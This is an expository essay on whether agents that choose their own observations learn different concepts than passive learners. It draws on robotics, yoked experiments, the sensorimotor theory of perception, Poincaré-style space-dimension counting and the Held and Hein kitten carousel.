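# Do Agents That Choose Their Own Observations Learn Different Concepts and Goals?

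## What it means for an agent to choose its observations

An active learner's own actions determine which observations it learns from, while a passive learner learns from observations that something else selected. A toddler emptying a cupboard is an active learner, and so is a program that learns a video game by playing it. A language model is a passive learner in its first stage of training, when it learns to predict text that people wrote and engineers collected. Psychologists have compared the two conditions since at least the 1960s, when one kitten of each pair in a famous experiment walked while the other was carried along. Philosophers still argue over whether perception could develop without action. The question matters to engineers for practical reasons, because recorded text and video are plentiful and a robot's own experience is slow and expensive to collect.

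Many experiments bear on whether choosing its own observations changes what an agent learns about the world. It is harder to tell whether it also changes which goals the agent pursues and how those goals go wrong. They can go wrong through goal misgeneralization, where a system competently pursues an unintended goal after training on a correct reward, or through reward misspecification, where the reward differed from what its designers wanted. Few experiments measure these effects directly, and much of what people believe about goals is inferred from results about knowledge.

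### Two robots and one video

A robot in a kitchen can turn its camera. A second robot, in the next room, receives the first one's video frame by frame but cannot turn any camera. We will call the first robot the turner and the second the watcher.

At every step the turner takes in a frame, then turns the camera one way or the other or holds it still. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose those actions from what it has observed. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) writes a policy as a probability for each possible action, given the task and the whole history of observations and past actions. The turner's world model is whatever in it lets it predict what will follow, including the results of its own actions. Researchers apply the term "world model" to anything from a video predictor to a full simulator, and it is useful to sort these models by their inputs.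 An action-conditioned model predicts the next frame from the history and the action about to happen. An action-unconditioned model predicts without that upcoming action, and if it learns from video alone, it has only the earlier frames.

Bare video is all the watcher gets. What it can learn from it is a mixture, summed over the actions the turner might have taken:

p(next frame | past frames) = Σ p(action | past frames) × p(next frame | past frames, action)

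The term p(next frame | past frames, action) describes the kitchen and the camera. The term p(action | past frames) describes the turner's habits. Suppose the turner swings left nine times in ten when a mug handle appears at the left edge of the picture. The watcher will learn that a handle at the left edge is usually followed by a mug in the middle. That is correct, but it is partly a fact about the turner. If the turner's habits change, the watcher's predictions fail even though nothing in the kitchen has moved. The watcher's model also can't predict what a swing to the right would have shown.

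Both robots convert what they receive into an internal code, called a representation, and predict from it. A representation can make prediction easy and still be useless. In Zhu's example, an encoder outputs the same constant for every input, so the next code is perfectly predictable but carries no information. The value of a representation therefore depends on which distinctions it makes. A modest working definition of a concept is a distinction that a learner's representation makes and its predictions or actions use. Suppose the turner saw a mug disappear behind the kettle. If its code now differs from the code for a kitchen with no mug, and that difference causes it to move the camera around the kettle, the robot has a concept of a hidden mug, whether or not it has a word for one. Philosophers usually require more of a concept, but experimenters can test for this kind in a rat, a child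 or a neural network. The definition also helps describe an ontology mismatch, in which someone states a goal using distinctions that the agent's world model does not make, or makes differently.

### Five things called "active"

The turner has several advantages over the watcher, and people use "active" for all of them.

An agent that chooses its observations can look where it is unsure and skip what it already knows. In *Self-Directed Learning* (2012), Gureckis and Markant describe an experiment on perceptual categories in which people who picked their own examples outperformed people who got random ones. The people who picked avoided examples they could already classify, which suggests why they did better. But the two groups differed both in the data they saw and in whether they controlled the selection. Separating these effects takes three groups with the same task and the same number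 of examples: one that chooses, one that receives the choosers' selections, and one that receives a random selection. If the second group does as well as the choosers, the choosers' advantage came from the data. If the choosers still do better, control itself helps. *Self-controlled practice and nudging during structural learning of a novel control interface* uses this reasoning to explain why its own experiment didn't need the second group, because its choosers did not beat the random group and there was no advantage to explain.

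Knowing what one did is separate from having chosen it. If the watcher receives a log of the turner's motor commands along with the video, it can learn an action-conditioned model without ever picking a view. Animals have such a log, called an efference copy, which is an internal record of a motor command that the nervous system can use to predict the command's sensory effects. A clean test of what the log contributes would give two learners identical frames but only one of them the log. This is easy to arrange with machines, because researchers can remove the action labels from a robot's record to make the passive version. Engineers can also guess missing labels with an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action from the observations before and after it. The model needs some labeled examples for training, and, as Zhu points out, several actions would sometimes have produced much the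 same change.

Turning a camera changes what the robot sees but not the kitchen. Switching off the stove to find out whether the kettle stops steaming is an intervention because it sets a variable from outside, so that the variable's usual causes no longer determine it. In one of the experiments that Gureckis and Markant review, adults worked out the wiring of a virtual circuit by switching four colored lights on and off and watching which others lit up. To isolate what intervention adds, an experimenter would show the same pattern of lights twice, once set by a person and once produced by the circuit itself. The experimenter would also have to keep fixed who sets the lights, because a bystander who sees a hand flip the switch also gets evidence from an intervention, without having chosen or done anything.

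A robot that only imitates learns from situations its demonstrators got into, but when it acts on its own it gets into different ones. In behavior cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce demonstrated actions, Zhu describes how a prediction error takes the robot somewhere the demonstrations barely cover, where it is likely to err again. An active learner trains on exactly those situations. In *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on video of people and then had robots improve from their own attempts and failures. Success across seven real-world tasks rose from 40% to 81%. The gain is large, but it can't be attributed to self-correction alone, because the robots also acquired more data, and data about their own bodies. A fair control would be a robot that receives equally many repaired failures, all produced by a different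 policy on the same hardware.

The remaining ingredient is the objective. Some agents receive an intrinsic reward, which is computed from the agent's own learning or influence rather than from an outside task. One such reward is empowerment, the largest amount of information an agent's choice of behavior can carry about the future state. Inferring an objective of this sort from behavior that looks exploratory is risky, as the glass knifefish illustrates. This small fish hides in a refuge and, when the refuge moves, swims back and forth to stay inside. In dim light it adds large extra movements. *Active Sensing Subserves Task-Level Control* (Lamperski, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) argues that these movements need not be information-gathering for its own sake, even though they look like it. The fish's receptors respond to change. In a simplified model, the sensory signal equals the fish's velocity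 times the local slope of the stimulus, so a motionless fish receives a signal of zero wherever it is. No controller can hold such a fish steady at a point, and the fish can stay near the point only if it keeps moving. The controller's whole task is to stay close to the target, with no reward for information. This is a mathematical result about a model. The broader claim that animals in general work this way is a hypothesis, which the paper supports with movement records from several species.

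To isolate the effect of the objective, an experimenter gives two agents the same body, sensors and freedom to act, and changes only the reward. The agents will still collect different data. To test whether the reward matters apart from the data, the experimenter also needs a second agent for each of them, which learns from the first agent's recordings under the other reward.

### Who moves the sensor and who decides

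Biologists and engineers have had the same trouble with the phrase "active sensing". *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition* (Tummala and Hartmann, 2026) proposes asking who controls what, rather than whether sensing is active, and distinguishes three kinds of control.

In mechanistic control, the agent uses energy to physically shape the signal that reaches its sensor. It can change how signals get there, as when an eye moves, or emit a signal and pick up what comes back, as a bat does. In strategic control, the agent adjusts its sensing based on what it has sensed so far and its internal state. It can do this by changing its movement or shifting its attention. Agentic control is the authority to choose how to sense in the first place.

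A robot that drags a touch sensor over a surface along a path an engineer fixed in advance, regardless of the sensor's readings, has mechanistic control but not strategic or agentic control. A person who sits still in a noisy room and follows one voice has strategic control but not mechanistic control. If someone else decided that the person must sit still and which voice to follow, the person also lacks most of the agentic control. A supervisor who tells a drone to inspect a bridge, and leaves the flying and the looking to the drone, has only agentic control.

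These kinds also have different effects in experiments. In a study that Tummala and Hartmann cite, people had to tell shapes apart by touch. They did better when they chose the movements and an experimenter moved their hand than when they moved their own hand along a path the experimenter had chosen. Deciding on the movements mattered more than making them. But choosing doesn't always help, because it takes effort that can outweigh the benefit. In another study, people were worse at following a tactile maze when they chose the route themselves than when they followed a prescribed one.

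The scheme is about sensing, so it leaves out intervening on causes and the content of the reward, which are two of the five ingredients. Agentic control comes closest to selecting data. Agentic control is an especially useful idea for robots because many of them learn from teleoperation, where a person steers the robot and engineers train a policy on the recording, so the robot does all the moving but doesn't choose any of the data it learns from.

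### Same input, different use

The standard way to isolate the effect of control is the yoked design, an experiment in which two learners receive the same or equivalent input but only one controls it. The experimenter records what the active learner chooses to see and shows it to the other. If the two then differ, the content of the data cannot explain the difference.

A yoked partner, who sees the same data as the active learner without choosing it, may learn differently for several reasons. Gureckis and Markant warn that the partner may find the lack of control distracting, or may lag behind because it never knows what is coming next. The active learner may also be more alert. A subtler problem is that the data suits the questions of the learner who chose it. Suppose the active learner suspects that the mug is behind the kettle and looks there. The next frame settles that question, but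 it is nearly worthless to a partner who was wondering about the sink. In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, Markant and Gureckis compared choosers, ordinary receivers and yoked receivers on category learning, and the results depended on the learner's role and the abstract structure of the problem.

One remedy is to yoke people to themselves, by replaying sequences they sampled earlier. Appelhoff, Hertwig and Spitzer (2022), in *Control over sampling boosts numerical evidence processing in human decisions from experience*, had 40 people view number samples from two options and then pick the option they expected to pay more. Everyone chose which option to sample, but one group also decided when to stop, while the other always had to take twelve samples. Everyone also judged replays. Half the participants saw replays of their own earlier sequences, and none of them reported noticing.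 Control over stopping made choices more accurate than in the replays and strengthened the trace of the numbers in brain recordings. Control over which option to sample did neither, which counts against the idea that choosing what to look at is what matters. Early visual responses were the same throughout, so the difference arose in how the brain processed the numbers after seeing them.

*Do it yourself* (Brod, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of making predictions when children could not choose what they observed. All 95 children, aged five to seven, saw the same series of demonstrations about how much water objects displace. Some predicted each outcome, while the others watched the predictions of a fictitious child, generated by a statistical model matched to each watcher's own starting beliefs. On the test afterwards, the children who predicted scored 91%, against 81% for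 those who watched. On new kinds of problem, they scored 75% against 67%. The effect is small, and on the new problems it was significant only in a one-tailed test. The improvement from the first test to the second did not differ reliably between the groups, perhaps because so many children were near the maximum score. Still, like the work on number samples, the result suggests that learners given the same input do not necessarily make equal use of it.

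Yoked experiments are easier to interpret with neural networks because networks do not get bored. If two networks have the same starting weights and training objective and receive the same inputs in the same order, they will make the same updates regardless of which one chose the inputs, leaving aside random noise in the computation. If the yoked network falls behind, the cause must therefore be something the experimenter allowed to differ, such as the starting weights. Networks with different starting weights can make different mistakes, so inputs that suit the network that chose them may still suit the yoked network less well.

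### Helpful, necessary, or part of the thing itself

Philosophers of perception distinguish three versions of the claim that activity matters for learning, from weakest to strongest. Activity is contextual if learning would still happen without it, but more slowly or less well. It is enabling if it is causally necessary for the learning. It is constitutive if it is part of the learning itself, as stepping is part of dancing.

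The claims require different evidence. The children who only watched predictions went from 41% to 81% correct, so making one's own predictions was at most contextual for that task. A single passive learner that acquires an ability refutes the enabling claim about that ability. The constitutive claim is harder to test, because its defenders can answer that the supposedly passive learner was active after all, since it was paying attention, or that it acquired a slightly different ability. Sometimes they will be right. But if they can always give such an answer, no experiment can refute the claim, and it becomes a proposal about how to use the word "learning".

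### Where current systems stand

The table classifies the main kinds of system in use in late 2026 by the five ingredients. The entries are based on how engineers train each kind, not on experimental results.

| System | Selects its training data | Knows its own actions | Intervenes on causes | Trains on its own mistakes in acting | Reward for exploration or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model pretrained on text or video | No | No | No | No | No |
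| Language model after reinforcement learning with tools | Within tasks that designers set | Yes | Inside the task environment | Yes | Only if designers add one |
| Robot that imitates recorded people | No | From action labels | No | No | No |
| Robot with gaze trained on recordings | Among views in the recording | Yes, for gaze | No | For gaze only | No |
| Robot that improves from its own attempts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if designers add one |

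Text is full of people's accounts of what they did and what happened next, so a language model pretrained on it learns from other people's interventions at second hand and is less cut off from action than the first row suggests. Zhu cautions that this does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions. The leading language models also receive further training after pretraining. *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* traces their path from imitating scraped web pages, through carefully selected text, to reinforcement learning in purpose-built environments, where a model's own outputs determine what it sees next. Vedder, who wrote the paper, expects robots to follow the same path, with reinforcement learning in simulation. Researchers have already tried general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude as robot controllers.

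Robots that move their own cameras are the cases most likely to mislead, because they may not have chosen the views they learned from. *ActiveScale* (2026) lists several recent systems that learn to control their viewpoint along with their hands, some from recordings of people doing both. In *EgoReveal* (2026), the recordings come from camera glasses, and the robot's policy learns to predict where a camera on an arm should go next by copying the wearer's head movements. Such a robot looks around when it is at work, but it was a passive learner in training because a person chose every view.

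Hari, Kerr and colleagues (2026), in *EyeRobot 2.0*, built the reverse case, a robot whose camera never moves but whose gaze is active in training. Software crops simulated eye views from wide stereo recordings of human-operated demonstrations. This works because a computer can calculate from the original picture what the camera would have seen if it had turned about its optical center. Reinforcement learning then trains the gaze by rewarding it for looking where the arm policy best predicts what the human operator did. The gaze therefore selects views of recorded events but cannot change the events themselves. The finished robots beat passive stereo policies trained on the same demonstrations by 40% on real tasks. Choosing where to look does not account for all of that gain, because the robots also saw the center of gaze in finer detail and planned their arm movements relative to the point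 of gaze. In simulation, the planning change alone gave a 20% improvement.

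## The claim that perceiving is knowing how sensations change with movement

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, argued that seeing is a way of acting. On this account, to see is to explore the surroundings with practical knowledge of how sensations change as the eyes, the body or the objects move. Movement, or at least a readiness for it, is therefore part of perception. If this is right, a passive learner lacks part of what concepts such as "straight" and "near" consist of, which is a worse problem than slow learning or missing data.

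### Signals without labels

The brain receives nerve impulses, and nothing in an impulse from the eye marks it as visual. In the nineteenth century the physiologist Johannes Müller held that seeing differs from hearing because the two use different nerves. The modern version adds that they also use different regions of the brain. O'Regan and Noë object that this does not explain why activity in one region should feel like seeing and activity in another like hearing.

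They introduce their alternative with a story about engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the *Titanic*. A sea monster scrambles the control cable, so the screens and dials stop making sense and the levers no longer do what they did. The engineers can recover by pressing each button and watching what changes, until they know which buttons move the vessel and which lights belong to its sensors. On this account, the brain starts out in the same position as the engineers.

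The engineers are looking for sensorimotor contingencies, the lawful relations between a movement and the resulting change in sensation. Some depend on the sense organ. Turning the eyes shifts the whole image, and blinking blanks it out. Blinking doesn't affect sound, but turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other. Other contingencies depend on the object. The eye sees only the near side of a cup, and the cup looks smaller from across the room, but a hand can close around it and feel most of it at once.

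A straight line is the best example of such a law. When someone looks from the middle of a long horizontal line to a point above it, the line's image on the retina bends, and the active patch in the visual cortex changes from a thick band to a thin banana shape. A brain that recognized straightness by the shape of that patch would have to correct for the distortion after every eye movement. But when the eye moves along the line, the line stays on the same receptors, so the signal does not change as long as the ends are out of sight. This is true however the signal is coded, and would be true even if someone crossed the fibers of the optic nerve at random.

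O'Regan's later book, *Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell* (2011), gives a similar account of the softness of a sponge. A person feels that a sponge is soft by pressing it and finding that it gives way. On this account, the softness lies in the relation between the pressing and the yielding, not in any single sensation during the squeeze.

### From contingencies to a different world

The argument runs roughly as follows:

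1. Nerve signals carry no label for the sense or the object that caused them.
2. Seeing differs from hearing, and a line from a curve, in how the signals change with movement.
3. A brain can find these patterns of change without knowing its own code.
4. Perceiving a thing consists in using practical mastery of its patterns now.
5. The patterns depend on the perceiver's sensors and on the movements it can make.
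6. A creature with other sensors or other movements would therefore perceive a different world.

"Mastery" here means a skill, not a set of facts. O'Regan and Noë illustrate it with a missile that follows a plane. When the missile turns left, the plane's image shifts to the right, and a working guidance system adjusts. A broken system may receive the same images and do nothing useful with them. People have a similar skill, since they can't say how the image of a curved surface distorts as they move, but they notice at once when new glasses change the usual pattern. O'Regan and Noë add that to be aware of something, a person must also use it in thought, planning or speech. A driver deep in conversation steers by the car ahead without noticing that it is red until the color is used in one of these ways.

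Reports from people who wore inverting goggles for weeks suggest that people relearn the skill of perceiving in separate parts. After 18 days in goggles that swapped left and right, one man saw cars driving on the correct side of the road, but their license plates still looked like mirror writing. If he had adapted by flipping a single inner picture, the plates should have looked normal too. O'Regan and Noë conclude that reading and judging which side things are on are separate skills, which the man had relearned at different rates. The reports are informal, though, and come from very few people.

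The argument depends mostly on the step from having mastery to perceiving. Someone who believes in inner pictures could accept everything before that step and add that the brain uses the contingencies to build the picture. O'Regan and Noë answer with experiments on change blindness, in which people miss large changes to a scene when a brief flicker hides the change. In a related flight simulator study, two of eight experienced pilots landed straight through a jet parked on the runway. These results count against a complete and detailed inner picture, but people could still have a sketchy one, or a detailed one that they fail to compare from moment to moment.

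"A different world" for another creature should mean a partly different set of distinctions, which is enough to matter for concepts. O'Regan and Noë discuss people who lack one of the three types of color receptor. These people can use many of the same regularities in how surfaces change the light, so their color experience should partly overlap with everyone else's. Even a creature with a very different eye would find that its sensations don't change when its eye moves along a straight line.

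### How an agent could discover space

The step about not knowing one's own code can be stated mathematically. *Is There Something Out There?* (Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal, 2003) describes an agent that sends motor commands and receives signals without knowing what either means. By comparing how the signals vary in three conditions, the agent can work out a number that describes the space around it.

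The idea goes back to the mathematician Henri Poincaré. Some changes in sensation come from outside the agent, but the agent can undo them by moving. These changes are called compensable, and Poincaré took them to be the root of the notion of space. The Neurorobotics Project's *Documentation* for a reimplementation of the method gives the example of an object that moves one meter away and so looks smaller. If the agent walks one meter forward, the object looks as it did before. If the lights dim instead, an agent that can only walk cannot restore the whole image.

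The agent first holds the world still, moves at random by tiny amounts and counts the independent ways in which its signals vary. Call that number p. It then keeps still while the world changes, which gives e. When both change together, it gets b. The number of compensable dimensions is

d = p + e − b

The formula is ordinary linear algebra. A compensable change is one that either the agent or the world could have produced, so it is counted in both p and e but only once in b. Subtracting b from p + e therefore leaves the overlap.

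In a toy case, an eye and two lamps sit on one straight rail, and the signals encode the signed distance from the eye to each lamp. If the eye moves one step to the right, the two distances change by (−1, −1). The eye can produce only multiples of that change, so p = 1. Moving the first lamp gives (1, 0) and moving the second gives (0, 1), so e = 2. Moving the eye and lamps in any combination still gives two independent changes, so b = 2. Then d = 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, which is right for a rail. The eye can undo the change by following the lamps if both move one step to the right, but not if only one moves. The counts stay the same if the two signals are replaced with any two independent mixtures of them, so the agent doesn't need to know how its signals encode the distances.

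In ordinary space the expected answer is 6, not 3, because a rigid body can slide in three directions and turn about three axes. *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, a follow-up by Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, tested this on a simulated rat's head with eyes, ears and whiskers. The program scrambled 90 sensor readings into 300 signals and moved the head through 300 scrambled motor outputs. The algorithm found 14 dimensions for the body, 27 for the nine light sources and 35 for both together, which gives 14 + 27 − 35 = 6. It also found the motor commands for those six dimensions. These commands moved the head as a rigid whole, whereas random commands had moved the head, eyes and eyelids in unrelated ways.

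What the agent finds depends on how it can move. In *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent*, Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues (2018) simulated a head that could rotate but not travel, with lights that moved over a sphere around it. The counts were 9, 6 and 12, so d = 3. They note that d would be 6 if the head and the lights could also change position. d can never exceed p, because an agent can't compensate for a change in more ways than it can move. This is the clearest support for the claim that creatures that move differently would perceive different worlds, and it doesn't depend on intuitions about experience.

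However, different kinds of movement can give the same number. It is 3 for a head that only rotates, and also for a creature that slides and turns on a flat floor, with two directions of travel and one axis of rotation. To tell these cases apart, the agent also has to learn how its movements combine. Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018) went further in this direction with a simulated retina that moved in a plane. Their agent learned a structure shaped like a plane combined with a circle, matching the retina's position and orientation.

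Some compensable changes are not spatial. Suppose the eye on the rail gains a pupil, the lamps can brighten and dim together, and a third signal registers overall brightness. The counts become 2, 3 and 3, and d rises to 2, although the rail still has one dimension. The Neurorobotics Project's *Source code for sensorimotor_dependencies.organisms* predicts the same for a simulated organism that controls its own pupils. *Space as an invention of biological organisms* accepts this kind of result and argues further that spatial notions require only compensable changes, not a real physical space.

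Estimating the counts from data is also much harder than the algebra. Philipona and colleagues acknowledge in their follow-up that the earlier method needed unrealistic accuracy. In a sample run of the reimplementation, the program's estimates give 10 + 5 − 11 = 4, while counting the simulated parts by hand gives 12 + 9 − 15 = 6. Laflaquière and colleagues got good results with a linear method when movements were about a millionth of a degree, and worse results as the movements grew. Part of their remedy is to have the agent change how it moves so that its data spread more evenly over the possibilities. Choosing its own data therefore gives the agent a real statistical advantage, but a well-designed set of recorded movements would provide it too.

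### Seeing with the skin

If seeing is knowing how sensations change with movement, people should be able to see through another sense organ. Paul Bach-y-Rita's tactile vision device, from around 1970, turns a television camera's picture into vibrations on the user's back or belly, with a resolution of at most about 20 by 20 points. According to O'Regan and Noë, in the earliest trials the camera stood still, and blind users mostly failed to identify the objects in front of it. Once they could move the camera themselves, they began to succeed, and they came to feel that the objects were in front of them and not on their skin.

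Users who had learned with the vibrators on their backs could switch to their foreheads without trouble. Once, when someone changed the camera's zoom and the image suddenly grew, a practiced user threw up his arms and jerked backward, away from an object in front of him, although the vibrations were on his back. This is an anecdote about one man, but his reaction is hard to explain as a deliberate inference from touch.

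O'Regan and Noë call the difference between the fixed and the hand-held camera an empirical verification of the core of their theory. This is too strong, and it seems to conflict with their earlier warning that they did not intend their data as a test in the usual sense. Users who moved the camera had control over it, but they also had more data, because a moving camera gives many views of the same object while a fixed one gives a still pattern. Only a yoked group, who feel vibrations from a camera that someone else moves, could separate the two effects. The nearest evidence is the touch study that Tummala and Hartmann cite, in which choosing the movements mattered more than making them.

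In *There is something out there*, a later study with a related device, Auvray, Hanneton and colleagues (2005) gave 60 people a head-mounted camera that turned pictures into sound and told them nothing about what it did. Participants more often discovered that the sound depended on their movements than concluded that there was an object or a space out there. Noticing that sensations depend on movement is evidently not enough to perceive an object, at least in a short session. A defender of the theory can say that participants had noticed the pattern without mastering it, but would then need a way to measure mastery that doesn't rely on the perception it is supposed to explain.

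A simpler device separates control from knowledge of movement better than the camera does. Charles Lenay attached a single light sensor to the finger of a blind or blindfolded person, who got a beep or vibration whenever the finger pointed at a lamp. If the person moves the hand 10 centimeters sideways, the finger has to turn about 11 degrees to recover the signal when the lamp is half a meter away, but only about 1 degree when it is 5 meters away. The person can therefore judge the distance only from how the signal changes with movement. Users report that they stop noticing the vibration and sense something in front of them, even when the device is silent.

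A listener could not learn anything about distance from a recording of the beeps alone. A recording of the beeps together with the positions of the arm would contain all the information the user had. Lenay's device therefore shows that someone who learns distance in this way must know about the movements, but not that they must have made or chosen them.

### Perceiving without moving

People can see a great deal without moving their eyes. In experiments that O'Regan and Noë discuss, observers picked out a target picture from a series that changed every 125 milliseconds, too fast for an eye movement. Electrical recordings from the scalp show that the brain can register an animal in a photograph within 150 milliseconds.

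They reply that such pictures are familiar, so a few telltale features are enough. When O'Regan and a colleague had people learn three unfamiliar symbols that vanished as soon as their eyes moved, learning took hundreds of trials. Even then, people often failed to recognize a symbol that appeared half a degree from where they had learned it. This is good evidence that eye movements help people form a representation that works across positions. But the participants did learn the symbols, so movement wasn't required for that task.

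Paralysis is a harder case. In *Action in Perception* (2004), Noë pointed out that people with quadriplegia keep the relevant skills and can still move their eyes and head. In *Understanding the Embodiment of Perception* (2007), the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa answered that people given drugs that block the muscles almost completely but leave the brain awake can still perceive, and can report it afterward. The 2001 account requires that an animal "must be exploring the environment," and on a plain reading these people are not exploring anything. A defender can reply that they still know, from decades of movement, what would happen if their eyes turned. O'Regan and Noë's example of a hand resting on a bottle supports this reply. The still hand receives little sensation, yet the person feels a whole bottle because the brain is ready for the narrower neck above and the rough label below.

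Treating perception as knowledge of how sensations change with movement saves the theory but weakens it, because perception then depends on what the perceiver has learned and is ready to use, and no longer on current movement. O'Regan and Noë also count shifts of attention as movements, so by their definition a paralyzed person who is paying attention is still active. Testing the weaker theory would require a person who could see but had never been able to move at all, and no ethical experiment could produce one.

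### Cause or ingredient

Ned Block made the most influential philosophical objection in a 2005 review of Noë's book. He argued that the evidence shows only that movement has a causal effect on perception. A beating heart is also necessary for seeing, but nobody thinks it is part of what seeing is. Once movement has shaped the brain, the resulting brain activity might be enough for the experience by itself.

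Dreams seem to support Block, since a dreamer has experiences without exploring anything. O'Regan and Noë reply that dreams are unstable, as their theory would lead one to expect. The writing on a card changes each time the dreamer looks at it, because no outside world holds it steady. That explains why dreams are poor perceptions, but Block's argument requires only that they are experiences. O'Regan and Noë also defend their theory as a change of framework, like the introduction of fields in physics, which changed what physicists meant by a force. A framework can be judged by how much it explains and what research it prompts, and theirs helped to prompt the work on change blindness. This is a fair defense of the framework's usefulness, but it doesn't answer Block, because everything the framework explains would also fit the view that movement is a cause of experience.

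Block's objection matters more than the reply for the question of what passive learners can know, because if movement is only a cause of perceiving, some other cause might produce the same knowledge.

### Whose movements

O'Regan and Noë credit the missile's guidance system with mastery of airplane tracking, but engineers could have built that mastery in without the missile learning anything. Similarly, an animal could get some of its mastery from evolution, and a robot could get some from recordings. The argument requires that the perceiver use its knowledge of how sensations change with movement, but not that it acquired this knowledge through its own past movements.

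Psychologists who follow James Gibson question the link between perception and particular movements. When a person moves forward, the image expands, whether the person is walking or riding in a car. A film taken from the front of a train contains the important regularities if they lie in how the image changes, but if they lie in how motor commands are paired with those changes, the film lacks the commands.

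A camera that pans along an endless straight line produces the same unchanging film as a camera that has stopped. A viewer needs a log of the motor commands to tell the two films apart and learn that the line is straight. Real films usually contain more detail, such as a crack in the wall behind the line, which would reveal the camera's movement. How much a learner loses without the log therefore depends on its data. With the log, learning from recordings is possible in at least some cases. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) trained a model of this kind entirely on recorded observations and actions.

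### What a learner that never acts should lack

An agent with fixed sensors, no movements and no record of another agent's movements has p = 0, so d = 0 however many dimensions the world has. Such a learner could still sort pictures and predict the next one, since both tasks need only regularities in its input. But it could not distinguish changes that moving could undo from changes that moving could not, so it could not form the idea of a place that stays the same when its contents change in the way Poincaré described.

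A learner trained on film from a moving camera, like the watcher with its video of the kitchen, is better off. Software can reconstruct a room from such a film, but its programmers supply the geometry of the lens and the assumption that most of the scene is still. The derivation shows only that a learner can't compare p, e and b without some way to tell the camera's movements from movements in the world. It leaves open whether a neural network could discover the geometry and the assumption for itself. A language model or a person blind from birth can also learn from words what other people found out by looking.

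If the film comes with a log of the camera's movements, the prediction changes, because the learner could acquire the same contingencies as the agent that made the recording if the recording covers enough movements. On the 2001 account, the learner would still not be perceiving while it studied the records without moving. But it could already have the concept of a hidden mug, in the modest sense that experiments can test.

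Giving each learner control of the camera would show how much of this claim is right. The learner that trained with the log should anticipate what its first turn will reveal, while the one that had only the film must first find out what its commands do. If the film-only learner catches up within a few turns, it had already learned most of the scene's structure and lacked only the connection to its own movements. If it has to learn the scene almost from the beginning, then O'Regan and Noë were right that knowing the scene consists of knowing how the view changes with movement.

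## Animals and people given the same input with and without control

In their 1963 paper, *Movement-produced stimulation in the development of visually guided behavior*, Richard Held and Alan Hein gave control to kittens that had only watched. People who believe that perception depends on action still cite the paper, usually to show that an animal cannot learn to see depth unless it moves itself. Later experiments make that unlikely, but they support a narrower claim about learning to steer by sight.

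### The kitten carousel

Held and Hein raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark and then put each pair in a lit drum with striped walls. One kitten walked in a harness at one end of a pivoting bar, while the other rode in a gondola at the far end and could not walk. A linkage passed the first kitten's movements on to the gondola, so both kittens saw the stripes go by in much the same way. The eight main pairs spent three hours a day in the drum, for a total of 9 to 63 hours per pair.

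The experimenters gave each kitten three tests. They lowered it toward a surface to see whether it would stretch out its paws before touching, moved an object toward its face to see whether it would blink, and placed it on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned floor just beneath one half and far beneath the other. The active kittens stepped down on the shallow side in all 120 of their descents. The passive kittens did so in 64 of 120, about the rate expected by chance.

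Some of the active kittens went from darkness to perfect scores after three days in the drum. Later accounts often mention only the cliff and overstate the exposure as three hours a day for eight weeks, or 168 hours. The real figures make the active kittens' success seem more impressive and the passive kittens' failure less drastic. The eight passive kittens from the main group also passed the tests after Held and Hein let them run free in a lit room for 48 hours.

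We can't tell from the recovery how much the passive kittens had learned in the gondola, because 48 hours is about as long as some active kittens had needed from the start. In a 1970 follow-up, Hein, Held and Gower gave kittens a period of passive riding and then let them take the active role for a few hours a day. These kittens needed significantly more hours to start extending a leg toward an approaching surface than kittens that had always walked, so the ride had apparently set them back. Held's theory offers an explanation: a kitten in a gondola still moves its own body, but what it sees has no regular relation to those movements, so it may learn to ignore what it sees when it moves. If so, the carousel gave its passive kittens misleading evidence as well as less control, and a neural network that learns from film and has no body would not have that problem.

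### Two eyes in one kitten

In another of the 1970 experiments, each kitten alternated between walking with one eye open and riding with the other open. The kittens later extended their legs correctly and avoided the deep side of the cliff when tested with the eye that had been open during walking, but failed both tests with the other eye.

Since the same kitten passed with one eye and failed with the other, weak legs, poor health or a learned habit of freezing when something moved in front of it cannot explain the passive kittens' failures in the original experiment. Boredom is harder to rule out, because a kitten that paid little attention while riding would have learned less through the eye that was open during the rides.

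If the kittens had learned a general concept of depth, they should have been able to use it with either eye, just as a person who learns to recognize a face with one eye shut can recognize it with the other. They seem to have learned something more like a skill that connected one eye to the legs. Similarly, in a third experiment, a kitten could guide its reaching only with the eye that had seen its paws. However, these kittens never had both eyes open together. Hein (1980), in *Animal Preparations to Assess Neurophysiological Effects of Bio-Dynamic Environments*, reported that a period of walking with both eyes open could let one eye guide behavior that it could not learn to guide alone. The lack of transfer between eyes may therefore be partly due to how the experimenters covered them.

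### Something worth looking at

Other laboratories had trouble repeating the carousel result. Richard Walk, who had helped to invent the visual cliff, suspected that the passive kittens had stopped paying attention. In 1988 he and his colleagues let some kittens that could not walk watch toy cars race around a track. Others rode in a go-cart that moved when they lifted their heads and closed a switch. Kittens in both groups could tell the deep side of the cliff from the shallow side, but kittens that had similar exposure to light and nothing to hold their attention could not.

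Walking is therefore not necessary for learning to discriminate depth, which makes it contextual rather than enabling in the terms used earlier. The passive kittens in the original experiment may have lacked only a reason to look, which would also explain the two-eye result. Interest is closer to a goal than to knowledge, but Walk's group measured depth discrimination, so any link between control and what the kittens wanted is an inference.

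The kittens in the go-cart still controlled where they went, so only the ones watching the cars test the idea properly. Even those could follow the cars with their eyes, and Hein's later work suggests that eye movement may matter more than walking. He cut the nerves that move one eye in dark-reared kittens, sewed the other eye shut and let them walk around a lit laboratory. For 12 weeks, five such kittens kept bumping into things. Then the nerves grew back, and a week after eye movements reappeared, the kittens crossed an obstacle course quickly without a collision. Hein cut the nerves of four other kittens in a way that prevented regrowth, and these still could not steer by sight a year later. Paralysis also blurs near vision, but kittens with mobile eyes and the same blur, produced with eye drops, learned within a week.

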